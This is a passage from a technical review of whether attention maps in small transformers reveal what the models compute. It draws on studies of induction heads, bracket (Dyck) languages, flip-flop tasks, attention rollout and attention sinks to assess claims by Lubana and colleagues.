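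Elhage and colleagues tested this on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the attention pattern still appeared. They also removed all contributions to the predictions from information that one head had copied and another had copied again. With the attention maps kept fixed, this had little effect on the loss, so what each head copies in this model can mostly be studied separately.

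The induction head's attention map is easy to interpret. The first-block head's map seems to show a preference for neighbouring words, which a reader could easily take for grammar, but the head's output also helps determine where another head attends. Elhage and colleagues write that a naive reading "can both be very informative and also misleading". They had to revise part of their own account because a software bug had hidden some of the connections between heads. The corrected diagram shows that two induction heads also rely on a head that attends to several preceding tokens.

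### Attention that recovers the rule behind the data

*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) provides the strongest theoretical case. In the sequences it studies, most positions have a parent, an earlier position whose token determines the probabilities of the token at the later position. Each position's parent is the same in every sequence, but the probabilities change between sequences, so the model has to learn the parents during training and work out the probabilities from each new sequence.

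One arrangement consists of pairs, in which the first token is the parent of the second. In "3 7 5 2 8 1 5", the pairs are 3 7, 5 2 and 8 1, and the model must predict the token that goes with the final 5. In the first block, 7 attends to 3, 2 attends to 5, and 1 attends to 8, so each of these positions then holds both its own token and its parent. In the second block, the final 5 attends to the position whose parent is 5 and retrieves that position's own token, 2, which is the answer.

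Nichani and colleagues trained models with two blocks, one head per block and no MLP, on 20-token sequences with a vocabulary of ten. The first block's attention weights came to link positions to their parents. Almost all the other parameters stayed small, and those that grew large were enough to carry out the calculation just described. When positions had two or three parents, models with a matching number of heads in the first block learned one parent per head.

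They also proved that training leads to this solution in a reduced model where only the two relevant matrices are trained, one after the other. Early in training, an attention weight grows faster the more information the attended token contains about the attending one. Any other earlier token is related to the attending token only through that token's parent, so it can't contain more information than the parent does. The weight on the parent therefore grows fastest. For a sequence of length T, its final distance from 1 is at most a constant multiple of 1/T. Positions without a parent spread their attention evenly.

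This map matches the rule very closely, but it would still mislead a reader who takes each row as an explanation of its own token. The row for 2 has its weight on 5, the token from which 2 was drawn. The model had already read 2, so this attention didn't help predict it. It helped later, when the model had to find a match for the final 5. The attention from objects to verbs in Lubana and colleagues' maps might work the same way.

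*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies a one-block model, where such indirect uses are impossible. In its main example, the next token depends on the previous 12, which form three groups of four with decreasing influence. After 60 training steps, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. By step 300, one head had shifted to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

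The model's predictions changed in the same order. They were closest first to a formula that uses only the first group, then to one that uses two groups, and finally to the full rule. Transformers that could see only the last four or eight tokens gave a similar result. This work compares each stage of the maps with what a model using just those words would predict, so it provides evidence about timing that Lubana and colleagues' maps lack.

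The rule can be split among heads in several ways, but training consistently gave each head a separate group. When groups overlapped, more than one sparse solution was possible, and the starting weights could influence which one the model learned.

### Trees and grammars

Larger models can have readable maps if their data are regular enough. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) uses sequences generated from a tree. A root symbol produces a pair of symbols, each of those produces another pair, and after four rounds there are 16. The model has four blocks with one head each, and it fills in one hidden symbol using the symbols on both sides rather than predicting the next token.

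The model's attention maps, averaged over 10,000 sequences, contain groups of positions that match the branches of the tree, and these groups are larger in later blocks. Averaging is valid because each position has the same place in the tree in every sequence.

The most convincing evidence comes from changing the data. Garnier-Brun and colleagues removed the dependencies above a chosen level of the tree and trained a new model. When only neighbouring pairs depended on each other, attention concentrated on neighbours. When only dependencies on the root remained, attention was nearly uniform. The tree-like pattern should have survived these changes if it had come from the architecture.

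Garnier-Brun and colleagues could also compare the model with the best possible answer, because an algorithm called belief propagation calculates the exact probability of each hidden symbol. The trained model's probabilities were close to the exact ones. Small classifiers applied to the internal vectors at each block could recover a symbol's ancestors up to about the level that the block should have reached. The researchers then designed a transformer that performs the exact calculation in four blocks, with attention compatible with the trained model's maps. They say this design is not an exact explanation of the trained model.

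One result suggests that simplicity alone does not make attention maps clear. The same type of model, with the same data and number of blocks, had less clear maps when it learned to name the root instead of a hidden symbol. To name the root, the output layer used all 16 positions at once, so the computation could be split among them in many ways. The maps were clearer for hidden symbols, where all the information needed had to reach one position. Next-token prediction has the same advantage, because the information must reach the last position.

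Allen-Zhu and Li show how much work it can take to find structure in the maps of a bigger model. They trained a model the size of GPT-2 small on grammars whose sentences run to hundreds of symbols, and found that its attention depended mainly on distance. To see what else was there, they calculated each head's average weight at every distance and subtracted it:

remainder = A_ij − average weight of that head at distance i − j

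If a head gives the token three places back an average attention weight of 0.30, and gives it 0.45 in one case, the remainder is 0.15. The remainders were larger when the attended token was the last in a phrase, larger still when both tokens ended phrases, and largest when those phrase endings were next to each other. This last result would mean little without subtracting the average, since a head that attends more to nearby tokens also attends more to nearby phrase endings.

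The pattern fits the textbook method for context-free grammars, which combines results for adjacent stretches of text. Allen-Zhu and Li don't claim to have found a particular version of that method, because there are exponentially many. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a transformer whose heads gather information in a similar way. This proves that a transformer could use such attention to process a grammar, but not that the trained model does.

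A model can learn the grammar well without attention that singles out phrase endings. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a version whose heads take a fixed, uniform average over windows of various lengths, so they can't single out those positions. On their hardest grammar, its predictions were closer to the true probabilities than the standard model's, with a divergence of 0.00112 against 0.00455 (0 would be perfect). A linear classifier could also recover the largest phrases from its internal vectors in 93.5% of cases, against 85.9% for the standard model. Versions with attention that depends on both content and relative position predicted best, so flexible attention does seem to help.

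### What the successes share

All these studies had more to go on than a map. The table lists the other evidence.

| Study | What the heads copy | Known best answer | Intervention or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajne and Moldwin | Plotted in full | Yes | None |
| Adhikari | Compared with the names' embeddings | Yes | Averaged the embeddings, removed one block's output from the next block's inputs |
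| Elhage and colleagues | Calculated from the weights | No | Random repeated text, removal of two-head contributions |
| Nichani and colleagues | Calculated from the weights | Yes, with a proof about training | Different arrangements of parents |
| Yüksel and colleagues | Inferred from predictions | Yes | Models with shorter contexts |
| Garnier-Brun and colleagues | Probed with classifiers | Yes | Models trained on weaker dependencies |
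| Allen-Zhu and Li | Probed with classifiers | Yes | Models with fixed attention |

The most complete cases are those in which the researchers traced what the heads copy all the way to the output, and there small size clearly helped. GPT-2 small has too many value vectors to plot against its predictions on one page. Simplicity made this additional evidence easy to collect, but it did not make the attention map sufficient on its own. Similarly, the simpler encoders in Jain and Wallace's experiments improved the agreement between attention and importance but did not make it close.

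These successes show that attention can be readable in small models, but not how common that is. Mahajne and Moldwin chose their task because a tiny model could learn it, and researchers rarely write papers about maps in which they found no pattern. Small models of bracket languages are also known to predict well with quite different maps.

Attention maps are much harder to interpret without other evidence, as a one-block model with 16 heads trained on short children's stories shows. Its developers looked at the maps for one paragraph and sorted the heads into those that depend on distance and those that depend on meaning. In one of the meaning-based heads, "the" and "a" attended to "banana", and so did the "the" before "park", where the model still wrote "park". The head may have made "banana" more likely but been outweighed by other heads, or it may have copied something else. Calculating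 the head's direct contribution to the logits would have helped to decide between these explanations, and would have been easy with only one block.

A targeted intervention can settle such a question for attention between a single pair of tokens. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) reports that attention from one token to another in the first layer was critical for following a particular rule. Setting this attention to zero made the model worse at following the rule but left the grammar of its output intact. Copying that layer's attention output into a neutral sentence made the model follow the rule there too. Similar interventions would be useful for Lubana and colleagues' model, whose attention maps could reflect either grammar or type constraints.

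That model has the known rules that most of these studies relied on, and its four heads are few enough to examine one by one. The published maps don't show what the heads copy. For each first-block head, one could calculate how much attending to each of the 200 verbs raises or lowers the logit of each of the 900 entities. This gives 180,000 numbers per head, and the language's list of permitted pairs identifies which should be high. A good match would be direct evidence that attention to the verb helps the model choose an object that fits, but a poor match would prove little because the calculation leaves out the MLPs and the second block.

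## Different maps with equally good predictions

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that a simple model will have meaningful attention maps. Its models had two blocks of one head each and vectors of 50 numbers, while the model of Lubana and colleagues has two heads per block and vectors of 128. Its language had only four tokens, compared with about 19,000, yet models that predicted it almost perfectly had very different attention maps from one another.

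### Brackets and the map a reader would expect

A Dyck language consists of balanced strings of brackets. "({})" belongs to it and "({)}" doesn't, because a closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open. The depth at a position is the number of brackets still open after it, so the depths in "({})" are 1, 2, 1 and 0.

After "({}", the next token can be ")" or any opening bracket, but not "}". The right closing bracket depends on one earlier token, the "(", much as the choice of an object depends on the verb in the language of Lubana and colleagues. A programmer would track the open brackets with a stack, adding each one to the top when it opens and removing it when it closes, so the bracket on top is always the next to close. In a stack-like attention map, the row of each closing bracket has nearly all its weight on the last bracket still open. In "({}", the row for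 "}" should point to "(", not the "{" it just closed.

In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) trained models with two blocks of four heads on strings of up to 50 brackets. They called a model compatible with a stack if the largest attention weight in at least one second-block head fell on the expected bracket. Models whose input began with a special starting token were perfectly compatible at the training lengths.

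Without the starting token, compatibility with the expected stack-like map was almost zero for two bracket types, even on strings of 40 to 50 brackets, where the model was nearly always right. But on strings of 76 to 100 brackets, the model with the starting token got 93% entirely right, and the model without it got 15%. The stack-like map was therefore a sign of a better solution, although accuracy at the training lengths didn't show the difference.

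*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) shows by construction how two blocks can do the task. The first block attends uniformly and averages +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing bracket. For "({}", this gives (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1/3, which is the depth divided by the number of tokens. The second block then attends to the latest opening bracket at the current depth, which in this example is the "(" at depth 1.

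### Why a matched pair has to cancel

Wen and colleagues asked which second-block maps would work if the first block supplied exactly the type and depth of each bracket. A matched pair such as "{}" has no bearing on what comes later, so its two brackets must cancel in the head's output:

exp(s_open) × v_open + exp(s_close) × v_close = 0

Here, s is the attention score that the current closing bracket gives to each bracket of the pair, and v is the value vector after it is multiplied by the output matrix and its mean is subtracted. The formula omits the softmax's division by the total because layer normalisation in this model rescales the head's output to a fixed length anyway.

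To see why the pair must cancel, suppose that each "{}" leaves a small remainder of (0, 0.1), while the unmatched "(" contributes (1, 0). After 100 such pairs, the sum is (1, 10), which rescales to about (0.10, 0.995). With more pairs, the output gets closer to the direction of the remainder. The same would happen if the string had started with "{", so the model's output would eventually no longer indicate which bracket was still open.

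The proof gives a condition on the scores alone. The difference between a pair's two scores must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to the pair, but it can be any size. For example, if the opening bracket always gets twice the weight of the closing one, their contributions cancel when the closing bracket's value vector is −2 times the opening bracket's.

This leaves a lot of freedom. In "({}", let the value vectors be (0, 0) for the starting token, (1, 0) for "(", (0, 1) for "{" and (0, −1) for "}". The following maps for the row of "}" all work:

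| Map | Start | "(" | "{" | "}" | Head's output | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-like | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | (0.97, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.25, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Mostly on the matched pair | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.45 | (0.08, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the third map, "{" and "}" together have 90% of the weight but no effect on the prediction, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the model relies on them.

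If several brackets are open, as in "({{}", each contributes in its own direction, and the MLP has to pick out the one at the current depth. Uniform attention therefore moves the selection from the head to the MLP, where an attention map can't show it, without making the task easier.

Wen and colleagues prove that a two-block transformer with uniform attention in both blocks can generate a Dyck language with strings of any length. The transformer needs a starting token because "(" and "((" would otherwise have the same average. Their proof uses a six-layer MLP in the second block, where an ordinary block's MLP has two layers, and it depends on where they placed the rescaling. In a standard GPT, the head's output would shrink as the string grew, so the result for unlimited length no longer holds. This hardly mattered for the short strings in their experiments, where trained models with attention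 fixed to be uniform were over 99% accurate.

They also prove an approximate version for imperfect models, in which the remainder left by a pair must shrink in proportion to 1/N for strings of length N. With two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and equal chances of opening and closing, the theorem applies only to strings of at least 33 tokens and requires a loss below 10⁻³⁹. These requirements are too extreme for the theorem to reveal much about the models people actually train, so the experiments matter more.

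### Forty training runs

The main experiments used two bracket types, a maximum depth of 4 and strings shorter than 28 tokens. Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could predict a closing bracket from everything before it, and every model was right at least 97% of the time. Many of the second-block attention maps were not stack-like, and the maps differed between random starting points.

To measure this, they trained each type of model from 40 random starting points and compared the resulting maps A and B on the same string:

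difference = Σ (A_ij − B_ij)²

The first string had four nested pairs of one type followed by four of the other. Later tests used a slightly different architecture and 19-token strings with two or three bracket types and a maximum depth of 4 or 8.

| Test | Second-block or later map | Average difference | Random maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested string | With position information | 2.20 | 2.85 |
| Nested string | Without position information | 2.27 | 2.85 |
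| Nested string | With a constrained first block | 0.24 | 2.85 |
| 19-token strings | Second of two blocks | 7.0–9.3 | 3.33 |
| 19-token strings | Third of three blocks | 23.6–25.7 | 3.33 |

The trained maps could still have something in common, even though 2.20 and 2.27 are close to the figure for random maps. A random row usually spreads its weight over many columns, so two random maps are far from being as different as possible. If two maps put their full weight on different columns in one row, they differ by 2 in that row alone. Nearly all of the 2.20 could come from one such row, or from small differences in every row.

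Some of the variation may also be harmless. The nested string has eight opening brackets, and at each of these the current token is the last open bracket, so the head doesn't need to look up an earlier one. After two of the closing brackets, no bracket is left open. Only six of the 16 rows need information about an earlier bracket, but the measure counts all 16. Reporting the difference for those six rows separately would be more informative.

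In the third block, the average difference between attention maps from different runs was about two thirds of the largest possible value, so the runs often attended sharply to different places. First-block maps differed by less than 0.25 because they were all close to uniform.

The value of 0.24 partly supports the expectation of Lubana and colleagues. In those models, the first block's output contained only the type and depth of each bracket, and separate runs learned very similar maps. But this simplicity came from the researchers giving the models the right intermediate description of the data. An ordinary small model, even with few heads or a short vocabulary, has to find that description for itself. Changing the form of the supplied description or the learning rate still produced quite different maps, most of which weren't stack-like. Agreement between runs therefore shows that a setting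 reliably leads to one solution, but not that it is the one a reader would expect.

The models' balance, meaning how well matched pairs cancelled, predicted their accuracy on longer strings better than the shape of their attention maps did. Wen and colleagues tested them on strings of 400 to 500 tokens, about 16 times the training length, and models with poor balance tended to do worse. They also tried a training penalty for changes in the output when a block of matched brackets is placed in front of a string. The penalty reduced imbalance and improved accuracy. When they trained on unfinished strings as well as complete ones, imbalance no longer predicted accuracy, but the penalty still helped.

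### Bracket models that do learn the expected map

Other small bracket models have consistently learned stack-like maps. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-block, one-head models on 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. The first block attended broadly, apparently to compute depth, and the second attended to the most recent open bracket. This is close to the hand-built solution, although the first block's value vectors also contained the bracket's type and position, which that solution doesn't need there.

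Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, used the same type of model and the same number of bracket types and levels. With vectors of 64 numbers, the second-block head gave the expected bracket a weight of 0.98 to 0.997, compared with about 0.013 for uniform attention. They report that this result was stable across random seeds, and that blocking this one connection made accuracy collapse.

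These results limit the conclusion of Wen and colleagues that stack-like maps should not be expected from standard training. The size of the language may explain the disagreement. In their proof, every combination of bracket type and depth has a separate direction in the value vectors. Two types and four levels need eight directions, which fit easily into 50 dimensions. Twenty types and ten levels need 200, more than can fit in the models of Friedman and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues. With that many brackets, selecting one by attention may be much easier than separating them in the MLP. This is only a hypothesis, since the largest language that Wen and colleagues tested would need 24 directions and the smallest in the other two studies needs 200. Training models of the same width on languages between these sizes could test it.

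It is unclear which group the model of Lubana and colleagues belongs to. Its vocabulary is large compared with the dimension of its vectors, which might favour selective attention. But its sentences average about ten tokens, and many contain only one subject and one verb, so few words could be confused in a uniform average.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) also provides some evidence from a transformer trained on natural language. It reports a circuit that recognises nested brackets, but leaves open whether the circuit works like the textbook algorithms.

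### Clear maps that mislead

A map can also look meaningful when the task doesn't require attention. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues describe transformers trained to copy a string of brackets, so the correct output at each position is the token already there. The residual stream contains that token, so a model can copy it without attending to other positions. A one-block model with over 90% accuracy nevertheless attended mostly to closing brackets. In a four-block model with over 96% accuracy, one head attended to particular brackets, another attended to closing brackets, and a third avoided one type. All three patterns are easy to describe, but a reader couldn't infer from them that the model is copying.

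The appendix gives a simple proof that maps alone can't guarantee an interpretation. Setting the final output layer to zero makes every prediction the same and leaves all the maps unchanged, whatever the queries and keys are. The proof shows only this, since ordinary training wouldn't produce such a model. The copying models are better evidence because they did come from ordinary training.

Whether interpretable heads matter more than others seems to depend on the test. Wen and colleagues compare two earlier studies. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads while keeping the rest of the model fixed, and found that the most important head in a layer usually wasn't interpretable. Voita and colleagues removed heads while letting the others adapt, and found that most of the remaining heads had recognisable functions. The second result is more encouraging, but the remaining heads may have changed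 so much that they no longer show what the original heads did.

Even an accurate reading of a map may apply only to familiar data. In each row of the second-block map, Friedman and colleagues set the largest weight to 1 and the rest to 0. A reader who looks only at the darkest square in each row makes the same simplification. For brackets nested no deeper than in training, the simplified model behaved almost exactly like the original. For deeper nesting, the original was correct about 75% of the time, and the simplified model did slightly better. When the original failed, its largest weight was often still on the correct bracket, but too much weight had moved to other positions. The full map could help explain these mistakes, which a reader would miss by looking only at the darkest squares.

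Reducing the queries and keys to four dimensions left nearly all predictions unchanged on familiar arrangements of brackets, but not on new arrangements that the original model handled almost perfectly. The reduced version kept coarse information, such as whether a depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a similar effect in a network without attention. Two dimensions were enough to preserve an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

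The problem also appeared in code models with four blocks of four heads, trained on Java. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time and measured how often the model's prediction stayed the same. When they simplified one particular head, predictions of words that had occurred earlier in the code stayed the same only 75% of the time in Java, and as little as 61% in languages the model had not seen. That head appears to be an induction head, so simplifying it changed predictions most often where the model had to find one specific earlier token.

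### Flip-flop languages

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses a task with only one bit to remember. A string consists of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores the bit after it, "ignore" leaves the stored bit unchanged, and "read" must be followed by the last bit stored. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0. One would expect the model to attend to the most recent write.

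Their standard model had six blocks of eight heads and trained on 512-token strings in which about 80% of instructions were "ignore". Models that appeared perfect on strings like these could still make occasional errors when writes were much rarer or more common. Error rates varied greatly between random seeds, and even between points in the same training run. An LSTM, an older type of network that processes a string one token at a time, made no errors in any of 100 runs. Adding rare types of string to the training data reduced the transformers' errors the most, but only six of 25 runs then had no detected errors.

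Transformers with an added penalty for diffuse attention had sparser maps that were easier to read. Some also made far fewer errors, but none of the penalties removed the errors completely. Liu and colleagues also looked at one-block, one-head models on a simpler version of the task, in which the model reports the stored bit at every position. One sharpened model attended exactly to the latest write, as expected. Another attended just as sharply to an early write and gave wrong answers. A model without the penalty sometimes gave its largest weight to the wrong token and still predicted correctly.

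This matters for Lubana and colleagues, who treat the appearance of a sparse pattern as a sign that the model has learned the language. In the flip-flop models, sparsity made it easier to see what a head attended to, but it didn't ensure that the head attended to the right tokens. Patterns other than the expected one can also be correct. If a string contains "write 1", then "write 0", then "write 1" again, attending to both writes of 1 also gives the right answer.

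A model's attention can also change within one string. A one-block model trained on 500-token strings was tested on a string of 834 tokens. It attended to the latest write at early positions, then gradually shifted towards recent tokens that contained no useful information. A map of only the early positions would have suggested that the model reliably attends to the latest write.

Very small weights are easier to interpret. Liu and colleagues point out that in a model with one block and one head, a weight of practically zero means the prediction doesn't depend on that token. In Lubana and colleagues' model, a reader would have to rule out every route through four heads before drawing the same conclusion.

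*Unique Hard Attention* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for the errors. With limited numerical precision, ordinary attention has the same expressive power as attention that chooses the leftmost of several equally good matches. A flip-flop needs the rightmost. The difficulty may be specific to the standard design. *PaTH Attention* (2025) changes how the model encodes position and proves that two blocks can then solve the task almost perfectly up to any chosen length. In the proof, each bit attends to its own instruction in the first block, and the second block finds the last bit that follows a write. Both maps would be easy to read, but the proof doesn't show that training would produce them.

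### Understanding one trained model

Researchers can understand a particular solution even when many others are possible. Wen and colleagues accept this and write that their results do not contradict attempts to work out the full mechanism of a given model. They object to methods that examine one component in isolation. A researcher who has the value vectors and the MLP as well as the map can explain the three rows in the table for "({}" by calculating that "{" and "}" cancel.

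This is a good reply to anyone who thinks varied maps make small transformers impossible to understand. It helps Lubana and colleagues less, because they rely on the maps and on knowledge of the language for their interpretation. Without the other components, the existence of several solutions is a reason to doubt the most natural reading.

Even when a single small trained network can be examined completely, its behaviour may not have a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network did this perfectly. Several different parts of it could each account for its behaviour, and each part had more than one valid description of its algorithm, even under strict causal criteria. However, this network has no attention, and a more demanding standard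 might exclude some of the explanations.

### What a few training runs can show

With enough evidence, a researcher can make a claim about one trained model from a single run, but a claim that transformers learn a certain pattern from a language needs more runs. For example, Sharma and colleagues trained a small transformer four times to match a verb to a singular or plural subject, and all four runs had an accuracy above 99%. In three of them, blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance, but the fourth model evidently solved the task another way.

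If a quarter of all runs reach an alternative solution, a sample of three will include none of those runs 42% of the time (0.75³). If half of all runs produce the expected map, all three will show it one time in eight. When a pattern appears in three runs out of three, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all runs that have it is 37%. When it appears in 40 out of 40, the bound is 93%.

The three training runs of Lubana and colleagues can therefore show that a pattern occurs, if it appears in each run's own map, but not that it is typical. More runs would especially help test their claim about timing. If attention to the subject rises near 30,000 iterations in one run and near 15,000 in another, while accuracy on descriptors improves at the same point in both, the rise probably has little to do with the ability. If the timing of the two varies together across 40 runs, the connection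 is much more convincing.

Researchers should compare the runs' attention maps in the rows where an earlier word matters, such as the row of the adjective before an object. If the maps differ in such a row but the runs predict equally well, researchers should then compare what the runs' heads copy.

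## What an attention weight leaves out

Even in a single trained model with a separate map for every head, a weight on an earlier word doesn't show that the word influenced the prediction. Lubana and colleagues observe that the adverb attends only to the subject, and add that "it copies that token's representation". Even a weight of 1 on the subject would not show this. A head copies a value vector, which in their model probably has 64 numbers, computed from the 128 in the residual stream. One head can therefore pass on only part of the subject's representation, and the map doesn't show which part, or how strongly.

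Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that corrections for several of these gaps have existed for years. A model with only two blocks avoids some of the gaps almost completely but is fully subject to others.

### The size of what a head copies

Each attended position adds its value vector, multiplied by the attention weight, to the head's output. A weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08, and a weight of 0.2 on a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4. The second position adds a vector five times as long as the first does, although its weight in the attention map is only a quarter as large.

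In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed plotting each attention weight multiplied by the length of its value vector, instead of the weight alone. They measured the length after multiplying the value vector by the output matrix. They tested this method in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of the value vectors' lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

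The correction made the largest difference for BERT's separator token, which marks the end of a passage. This token receives very large weights but contributes little because its value vectors are short. Across all heads, the rank correlation between its weight and the length of its value vectors was −0.69. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so their weights are not systematically misleading, but they still leave out vector length, which varies from word to word.

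Common words also had shorter value vectors than rare ones, while attention weights hardly depended on how common a word was. This could matter in the language of Lubana and colleagues, where each preposition occurs far more often than each noun. If their model also gives common words shorter value vectors, its attention maps overstate how much prepositions and linking verbs contribute and understate how much subjects do.

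Using fewer blocks doesn't solve this problem, since even a one-block model has value vectors of different lengths. But it makes the correction easy, because there are fewer weights to multiply. A one-block model with four heads has only 112 unmasked weights for a seven-token sentence.

The correction is still incomplete because it uses the value vector's length and ignores its direction. In the toy model with "old man was", reversing the value vector at "man" made "tall" much less likely but left the vector's length the same, so a value-weighted map would not change. To tell whether a word raises or lowers the probability of "tall", one has to calculate its effect on the logits.

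### What a position holds after the first block

From the second block on, attention weights apply to vectors that already mix information from several words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) measured how well attention weights identify important words at different depths. The model had six blocks of eight heads each and, like that of Lubana and colleagues, a residual stream of 128 numbers. It took a sentence up to a missing verb and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. For example, the verb after "the key to the cabinets" should be singular because "key" is singular.

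They measured each word's importance by replacing it with a token for unknown words and recording the change in the probability of the right answer. They then ranked the words by importance and compared this with their ranking by attention from the special token that the model used for its answer. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Block | Attention weights | Attention rollout |
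|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The attention weights were a fairly good guide to the importance of words in the first block and almost useless in the second. These numbers may not carry over to a two-block model, where the second block is also the last, and results varied a lot between sentences. Still, the results suggest that one round of mixing can be enough to stop attention weights from tracking the importance of words.

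The column labels still carry some meaning. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that BERT strongly mixes information from different words, but a position's own word usually remains the largest single contributor to its vector.

Attention rollout, the last column of the table, traces weights back to the original words. It averages the heads in each block and then mixes the result half and half with a map in which every position attends only to itself. The second half represents the residual stream, which carries each position's vector forward unchanged. Finally, it multiplies the mixed maps together, so for two blocks

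rollout = A₂ × A₁, where A = 0.5 × attention map + 0.5 × identity

Suppose "in" gives 0.9 of its first-block attention to "verb64" and 0.1 to itself, while "eAdj1" attends only to itself. In the second block, "eAdj1" gives 0.9 to "in" and 0.1 to itself. After mixing, each 0.9 becomes 0.45 and each 0.1 becomes 0.55. Rollout gives "eAdj1" a share of 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.20 from the verb, 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.25 from "in" and 0.55 from itself. The verb's share comes entirely through "in", since neither map has any weight from "eAdj1" to the verb.

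The order of the blocks matters. Lubana and colleagues describe a chain in which the verb attends to the adverb and the adverb attends to the subject. This chain carries information about the subject to the verb only if the adverb attends to the subject in the first block and the verb attends to the adverb in the second. In the opposite order, the verb attends to the adverb before the adverb has received any information about the subject. Multiplying the maps takes this order into account.

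Rollout has its own weaknesses. In the example, it gives the preposition a larger share than the verb, although only the verb narrows the choice of object. It ignores value vectors and MLPs, and assumes the heads and the residual stream contribute equally. It also favours early words in models with a causal mask, as Abnar and Zuidema warn, because more positions can attend to them. With three positions and even attention in both blocks, rollout for the last position gives 0.32 to the first word and 0.24 to the second.

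*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on models that generate text and found that it did much worse than a method that manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. On a question-answering test, rollout's average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the other method. Rollout also doesn't take the output distribution into account, so it can't explain why a model gives one next token a higher probability than another. Researchers still use rollout, sometimes with more modest claims. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) states that "influence" in its analysis means only what the rollout calculation passes along, which may differ from what happens to the model's internal vectors.

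Attention rollout is hardly necessary for a model with two blocks of two heads. Such a model has only four pairs of a first-block head and a second-block head, so one can trace each pair separately, including what each head copies.

Looking at the blocks separately may also help show which word a row is about. Kobayashi and colleagues give the example of a German-to-English translation system that had just produced "a" and was about to produce "student". Its earlier layers attended to "ein", the German for "a", and its later layers to "Schüler", the German for "student". If a two-block model works similarly, its first-block rows are mainly about the word that labels them, and its second-block rows about the next word. Strong attention from an object to its verb would then be easy to explain in the first block but harder in the second.

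### Predictions that bypass attention

Information about the current token can reach the output through the residual stream and the MLPs without passing through any attention head. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, designed a task that separates this route from attention. Each sequence is a start token followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. But if the current character is "t", "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the previous one, so "h" followed by "t" is followed by another "h".

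A model with one block and one head learned this almost perfectly. When Guo and colleagues removed the head's output, the model could no longer copy, but its other predictions were as good as before. When they removed the MLP instead, the other predictions became almost random, while copying remained much better than chance. The head was therefore irrelevant to the prediction for 61 of the 64 characters, although the map had a full row of weights for each.

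Using fewer blocks doesn't remove this gap. Most predictions in Lubana and colleagues' relative example sentence don't need any particular earlier word, but each prediction's attention weights must still sum to 1 in every head.

### Why softmax produces attention sinks

A head with nothing useful to copy can't set all its weights to zero, but it can produce almost no output by putting its weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero. Such a position is called an attention sink. In Guo and colleagues' model, ordinary characters attended mainly to the start token, which had the shortest value vector in the sequence.

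Guo and colleagues attribute this to two processes that reinforce each other. When the start token's value vector is small, attending to it does little harm, so training raises its attention scores. Once the token gets most of the attention, anything in its value vector would disturb many predictions, so training shrinks the vector further. When they replaced the softmax with ReLU, which allows all weights to be zero, the sink disappeared and the model still learned both parts of the task.

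Both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect after 1,000 training steps, but the attention sink on the start token kept growing long afterwards. Lubana and colleagues report that their maps for relative sentences became sharper after the model had mastered the verbs. Guo and colleagues' results are a reason not to interpret this sharpening as further learning about the language.

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models need a sink to solve a task with one trigger token per sequence. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the vectors so far, excluding the start token. Everywhere else it must output zero.

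Suppose a one-layer model gives an ordinary token a weight of 0.2 at a position where the output should be zero. That token's value vector must then be almost zero. But the value vector is the same whichever position attends to it, so the token would also add almost nothing to the average at the trigger. Only the start token can safely have a value vector of zero, because it never belongs in the average. As the model's error approaches zero, the weight on the start token must therefore approach 1 at every position except the trigger. For models with several layers, the proof guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some position.

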